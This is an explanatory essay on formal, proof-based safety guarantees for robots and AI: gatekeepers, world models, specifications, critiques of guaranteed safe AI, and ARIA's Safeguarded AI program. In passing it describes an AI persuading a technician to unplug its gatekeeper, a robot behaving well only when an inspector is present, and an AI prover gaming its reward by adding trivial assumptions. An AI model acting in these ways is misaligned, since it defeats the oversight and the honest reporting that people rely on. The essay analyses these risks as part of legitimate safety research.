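Forbidding the robot from holding an open cup of water above a laptop takes a new rule, such as "never hold an open container of liquid above electronics". While the hand holds the cup, the filter can enforce this rule by treating the laptop as a column that reaches to the ceiling. If the laptop measures 35 by 25 cm and the designer adds 10 cm on each side, the column measures 55 by 45 cm. The barrier theorem then applies to the column as to any other obstacle. But some other component has to recognize that the cup is open and contains water, and that the flat gray object is a laptop.

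RoboGuard's method would not be enough to enforce a rule against moving a cup over a laptop if the planner's only command were "place the cup on the tray". That command is the same whether the arm moves over the laptop or around it. Ferrando proves that if two histories produce identical observations but require different answers, no monitor limited to those observations can always be right. So the rule has to apply where the software chooses the arm's path.

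The column may also leave the robot stuck. If the VLA model learned to carry cups in a straight line, the arm will stop at the column's edge, still holding the cup. A person would move the laptop first, but the robot can do that only if its planner proposes it, and proofs about the filter don't make that more likely.

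## Can the method be extended to general guarantees about AI?

Each proof described so far rules out one kind of accident for one kind of machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of the same form for AI in general. Its examples include driving cars, helping people at home, diagnosing diseases and stabilizing the climate. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

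In their definition, a *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It can include probabilities, and it can leave a quantity open within limits.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It might require, for example, that the probability of a robot injuring anyone in a year stays below one in a million.
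- The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It supplies either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The verifier can check the AI's output, so the AI itself can remain a black box. Suppose a language model plans routes for a hospital robot. It submits each route with a proof that the robot will keep its distance from patients, and the robot moves only if a small, trusted program accepts the proof. Supporters call such a program a *gatekeeper*. Similarly, GPT-5 wrote proofs about hybrid systems and KeYmaera X checked them.

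Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, and one that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. A standard set of tests is a level 2 verifier, and the collision rates for VLA filters belong at about that level.

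### What carries over from hybrid controllers

A verified hybrid controller already has all of these parts:

| Part | Corridor robot | AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| World model | d′ = −v, with speed at most V and cycles of at most ε | Machines, people and institutions, partly learned from data |
| Safety specification | d ≥ 0 at all times | Limits on the probability of harm, ideally set by public deliberation |
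| Verifier | KeYmaera X | Provers and probability calculations, with AI doing much of the work |
| Runtime monitor | Checks commands and motion | Checks whether observations still fit the world model |
| Fallback | Stop | A trusted backup suited to each use |

Both guarantees are conditional and rely on the Simplex architecture, but the general guarantee is broader in scope. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so a more ambitious specification makes the model harder to build. A model for d ≥ 0 needs one distance, one speed and a timer, while a model for "no human comes to harm" needs to cover medicine, psychology and anything else that affects whether someone gets hurt.

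### The claim that only proofs will do

*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by two of the same authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, makes a stronger claim. Its subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any task as well as a person. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for the whole machine, starting with its sensors, memory and processors, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. People would need to trust only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, without having to understand the AI or its proofs.

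The argument that only provable safety would work is roughly that a very capable AI will find any weakness, and that proof, unlike testing, can show that there are none. But a proof rules out only the weaknesses represented in its mathematical model. A theorem about the gatekeeper's circuits, for example, doesn't rule out an AI persuading a technician to unplug the gatekeeper. And even if nothing else would work, provable safety may not be achievable.

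Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges that supports a more modest claim. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of civil engineering reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this largely with measured material strengths and safety margins, so the comparison is better evidence for explicit models than for proofs. It is also limited because an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for weak points in its safeguards.

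### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. He concludes that at best we will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Even with complete rules, nobody could collect good enough data about the starting state. His main example is predicting whether a new virus would harm people. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life.

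Every proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept. That alone doesn't make the guarantee weak, because a model can be incomplete and still be safe. The corridor robot's model leaves out the motor, the tires and almost everything else in the building. But if V is the robot's top speed and nothing else moves, the distance can't shrink faster than the model allows. Supporters similarly reply to Dickson that the model has to include everything that can happen, but doesn't have to predict what will.

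The argument about starting data has the same gap. If a robot's distance sensor has a known maximum error, a wider margin makes up for it. In other systems, small errors grow. An error of 1 mm that doubles every second exceeds 1 m after ten seconds, and soon any outcome is consistent with the model. Whether Dickson is right about a particular machine therefore depends on physical facts, such as how fast errors grow and whether anyone can establish firm limits on them.

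Supporters have suggested a conservative test even for viruses. A computer would reject any virus with a protein that could get it into a human cell, without having to simulate a body. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it requires reliable predictions of how thousands of proteins interact, and it covers only infection. A DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, for example by encoding a toxin.

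Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, whatever happened before. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a robot that decides ten times a second, a p of one in a million gives a guarantee of 96.5% for an hour but only 42% for a day. A guarantee of 99% for a year of continuous operation requires a p of about one in 31 billion. The formula is correct, but testing can't establish a p that small. The robot would have to run for about 300 years without a single model error before we could be 95% confident of it. An engineer would instead have to justify p from physical knowledge, such as the strength of a brake, and we have no comparable knowledge of what people will do.

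One of their weaker replies is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one way of doing harm, which isn't enough for a guarantee that has to cover all of them. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

Another argument for world models is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to use an explicit model where one exists, but it doesn't show that one exists for a given task. Waymo has strong evidence about the safety of its cars without a complete model of traffic.

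### Has the difficulty only moved?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) is an objection from someone who works in the field. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, and he likes formal verification as one method among several. He considers it hopeless to reason directly about the weights of a model with billions of parameters. A gatekeeper avoids this by checking outputs. But he tells people who propose a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

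Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves, but that can be progress if the new question is easier to answer. For the corridor robot, the proof replaces "Will this program ever hit the wall?" with questions like "Does every cycle take at most 0.2 s?", which an engineer can answer with a clock. In his own example, he criticizes a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. There the new question is harder, because it is about all of human biology instead of one machine. He compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

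Omohundro says the intended proposal was simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it can't make anything else. More generally, he wants engineers to design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify the world as they find it. The European train system and the redesigned surgical robot support his view, since in both cases the design made a proof manageable.

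But after the redesign, the proof shows only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board has to judge whether the sequences on it are harmless. A laboratory that studies new sequences would need the board's approval for each one, and a criminal could use an older machine. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily check whether a machine matches the one in the proof. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but how well these resist tampering is another physical fact that someone has to test.

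The observation that the difficulty moves doesn't justify preferring threat modeling. Someone who lists threats has to make the same assumptions about the world, and a proof attempt can expose a threat that isn't on the list, as it did with the surgical robot's narrow wedge. Neither argument settles the empirical question of which method finds more problems for the same effort.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a world of verified software tools would be stable. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks. And if someone builds a powerful AI that only answers questions, somebody else will ask it which action a robot should take next and have the robot carry out the answers in a loop. A gatekeeper works only if every command has to go through it. An engineer can ensure this for one robot with wiring, but ensuring it for all users of a widely available model would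 take laws and enforcement.

### Harms that are hard to define

Even with a perfect world model, a guarantee would require a definition of harm. Collision is easy to define. In the corridor robot's model, the robot is in collision in any state where d < 0, so anyone who knows the state at one moment can tell whether it is in collision.

Deception, by contrast, depends on the AI's internal data. Suppose a home robot tells its owner that the stairs are dry when they are wet. The robot made a mistake if its sensors missed the water, but it deceived her if its map shows the water. The stairs, the owner and the words are the same in both cases, so a rule against lying has to refer to what the AI "believes". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are difficult to extract from a black-box model.

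Engineers could instead require every report to match a record. For example, a sensor in the lock would have to confirm that the door is locked before the robot could report locking it. This works for a short list of reports. But a robot that knocks over a vase with a tray could still mislead people by truthfully reporting that its hand never touched the vase.

Some deception is visible only when we compare runs. A robot might drive carefully whenever an inspector is present and recklessly at other times. To forbid this, an engineer has to require the same behavior in two situations that differ only in the inspector's presence. Computer scientists call a condition that compares runs a *hyperproperty*, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow such conditions in a specification. The requirement can't be expressed as a region of the robot's states, but an engineer can sometimes model two copies of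 the robot side by side, so that a difference between them becomes a region of the combined states. The model still has to include whatever the robot uses to recognize an inspector.

A robot can also cause harm through other people's actions. If it hands someone a kitchen knife, the outcome depends on what that person does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people as a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If the set includes everything a person could do, the robot can't hand over a knife or even a frying pan. If it includes only reasonable behavior, as in the RSS rules for cars, the guarantee doesn't hold when people behave unreasonably. In traffic, engineers can at least describe reasonable behavior with speeds and braking rates. For a chatbot's advice, they would need a model of what the listener believes and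 wants.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research program of the same name, suggests comparing the AI's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose a frail person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on a given day. The specification might let a care robot raise this to at most 1.01 in 1,000. The comparison leaves out falls that would have happened anyway, but the model has to predict the risk both with and without the robot, accurately enough to detect a difference of one in 100,000. It is also not always clear what doing nothing means, and a robot halfway through lifting someone out of bed can't safely do nothing.

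Finally, harmless steps can add up to a dangerous situation. Suppose a robot moves a chair next to the balcony railing while it cleans the floor, opens the balcony door to air the room, and leaves to fetch a mop. A small child can now climb onto the chair and over the railing. An invariant can exclude the region of states in which the chair is by the railing, the door is open and the child is alone, if someone has thought of that combination. With 50 such conditions in a home, there are 19,600 combinations of three and 230,300 combinations of four, far too many for a person to examine.

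The problem is worse when the steps involve several machines or companies. If someone orders fragments of a dangerous DNA sequence from different suppliers, no single supplier's records contain the forbidden combination. The specification is simple, but nobody observes the whole state it applies to.

### Ways of writing the specification anyway

One approach is to forbid more than necessary. The desk example does this by keeping cups out of the column above the laptop, even though most cups carried there would not spill. Such rules are easy to verify, but they make the machine less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme version, which requires that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world and would be strange for a robot, since robots are built to move things.

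Another approach is to learn the specification from people's behavior, but even unlimited data usually fit more than one explanation. Suppose a homeowner always steers the robot around a rug with a lamp on it. She may be worried about the rug or about the lamp, and we can't tell which from her choices until someone moves the lamp off the rug.

Engineers can also write the rule in logic and use neural networks to identify what it refers to. The rule might be that the robot never holds an open container above electronics, with one network recognizing open containers and another recognizing electronics. A proof then covers only what the networks recognize as open containers and electronics. Their errors become more dangerous when a planner searches for the best plan that passes the check. If the check wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000 and the search includes 100,000 harmful plans, about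 ten will pass. These may well score best, since skipping a precaution often saves time. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people or machines optimize for it.

To prevent physical harm, it often helps to specify the behavior of the whole machine instead of each part. An engineer can require a car to keep its distance from every object without defining which images contain a pedestrian. The car still has to perceive the objects around it, but the specification no longer depends on how to define them in images. This works because bodies occupy space, so the requirement can be stated as a distance, whereas deception has no equally convenient physical quantity.

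AI can also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it look for cases where two drafts disagree. If one draft forbids holding liquids above electronics and another forbids holding them above anything plugged in, the drafts disagree about a laptop running on its battery, and a person can decide which is right. This seems the most promising of the approaches, because AI finds cases that people forget but people still make the decision. But it can't show that it has found every case.

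### Is part of a guarantee worth having?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer many of these objections by saying that partial successes are useful. They list three examples, none of which needs a definition of harm: computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted area or that someone can switch off remotely.

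For ordinary accidents, the reply is sound if the guarantee doesn't make other accidents more likely. If a machine can fail in ten equally likely ways and a proof rules out nine, it will fail 90% less often. The reply is weaker when a person or AI is trying to cause harm, because they will look for the tenth way and use it. Ruling out the other nine may do little more than delay them. This matters because Dalrymple and colleagues motivate their proposal partly by the risk that AI might work against its users.

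Critics also object that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. Supporters concede part of this. They don't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, and they recommend it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that science describes well. On this view, guaranteed safe AI is a way to use powerful AI for certain jobs, so its supporters now defend a narrower claim than the name suggests.

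### What cheap proofs change

Much of the case for expanding the method now depends on AI that writes proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

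In early 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a strong result about an important program, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy the specification, which doesn't require compressed files to be smaller. Even in software, where the world model is just bits, people still have to check whether a specification is missing requirements.

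Cheap proofs make it practical to prove a controller safe again after every software update, to try the proof with weaker brakes or a slower computer, and to remove each assumption in turn to see whether the proof needs it. Models can also be more detailed, since an AI can handle invariants with 14 parts. The remaining work is measurement. If proof work makes up 80% of a project's cost and the rest goes into modeling and testing, even free proofs would only cut the total cost to a fifth.

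AI can also help with the modeling. Dickson expected major help only from AI that far exceeded human ability, which looks too pessimistic given how fast AI has advanced since. But a computer can't determine how a particular set of brakes wears without data from those brakes.

An AI that writes both the model and the proof can also make the theorem trivial by adding assumptions, such as that an obstacle will jump out of the way. A proof checker will accept these assumptions, and an AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to add them. Ammann writes that as proofs grow, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully.

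### What Safeguarded AI has funded and delivered

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, train AI to use them, and demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

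ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects for the mathematical part. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. One project, at the University of Birmingham, studies certificates that do the job of a barrier function when a system's behavior is partly random. The updated *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 had closed by September 2026.

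Nine more teams received funding to work on applications, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. One of them, SAILS, studies drug supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has held more than 80 interviews with people in the industry, produced a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and selected promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products.

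The other parts of the plan changed. In November 2025, ARIA canceled the £18 million track for training specialized AI and moved the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought ARIA was more likely than not to reject all the applicants.

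ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, assuming that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

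Its main new effort is a £20 million call for verified software that can withstand attacks. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes three to six teams that will each receive about £2.5 to £3.5 million and work in eight-week sprints, while a separate team tries to break what they build. A good precedent is an American military program that ran from 2012 to 2017, in which expert attackers failed to break into verified flight software, including software for a manned helicopter. In mid-November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still listed the first-round winners as unannounced. Applicants in the next round were due to hear by November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

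ARIA reports no machine operating under the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. It called off the physical demonstrations before they could test the approach, so the lack of such a machine doesn't show that the approach fails. ARIA attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modeling the world. Still, the change moved the program to software, where the critics' objections are weakest because software has exact rules and a known starting state. Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal and describes one possible design, which is again the Simplex architecture.
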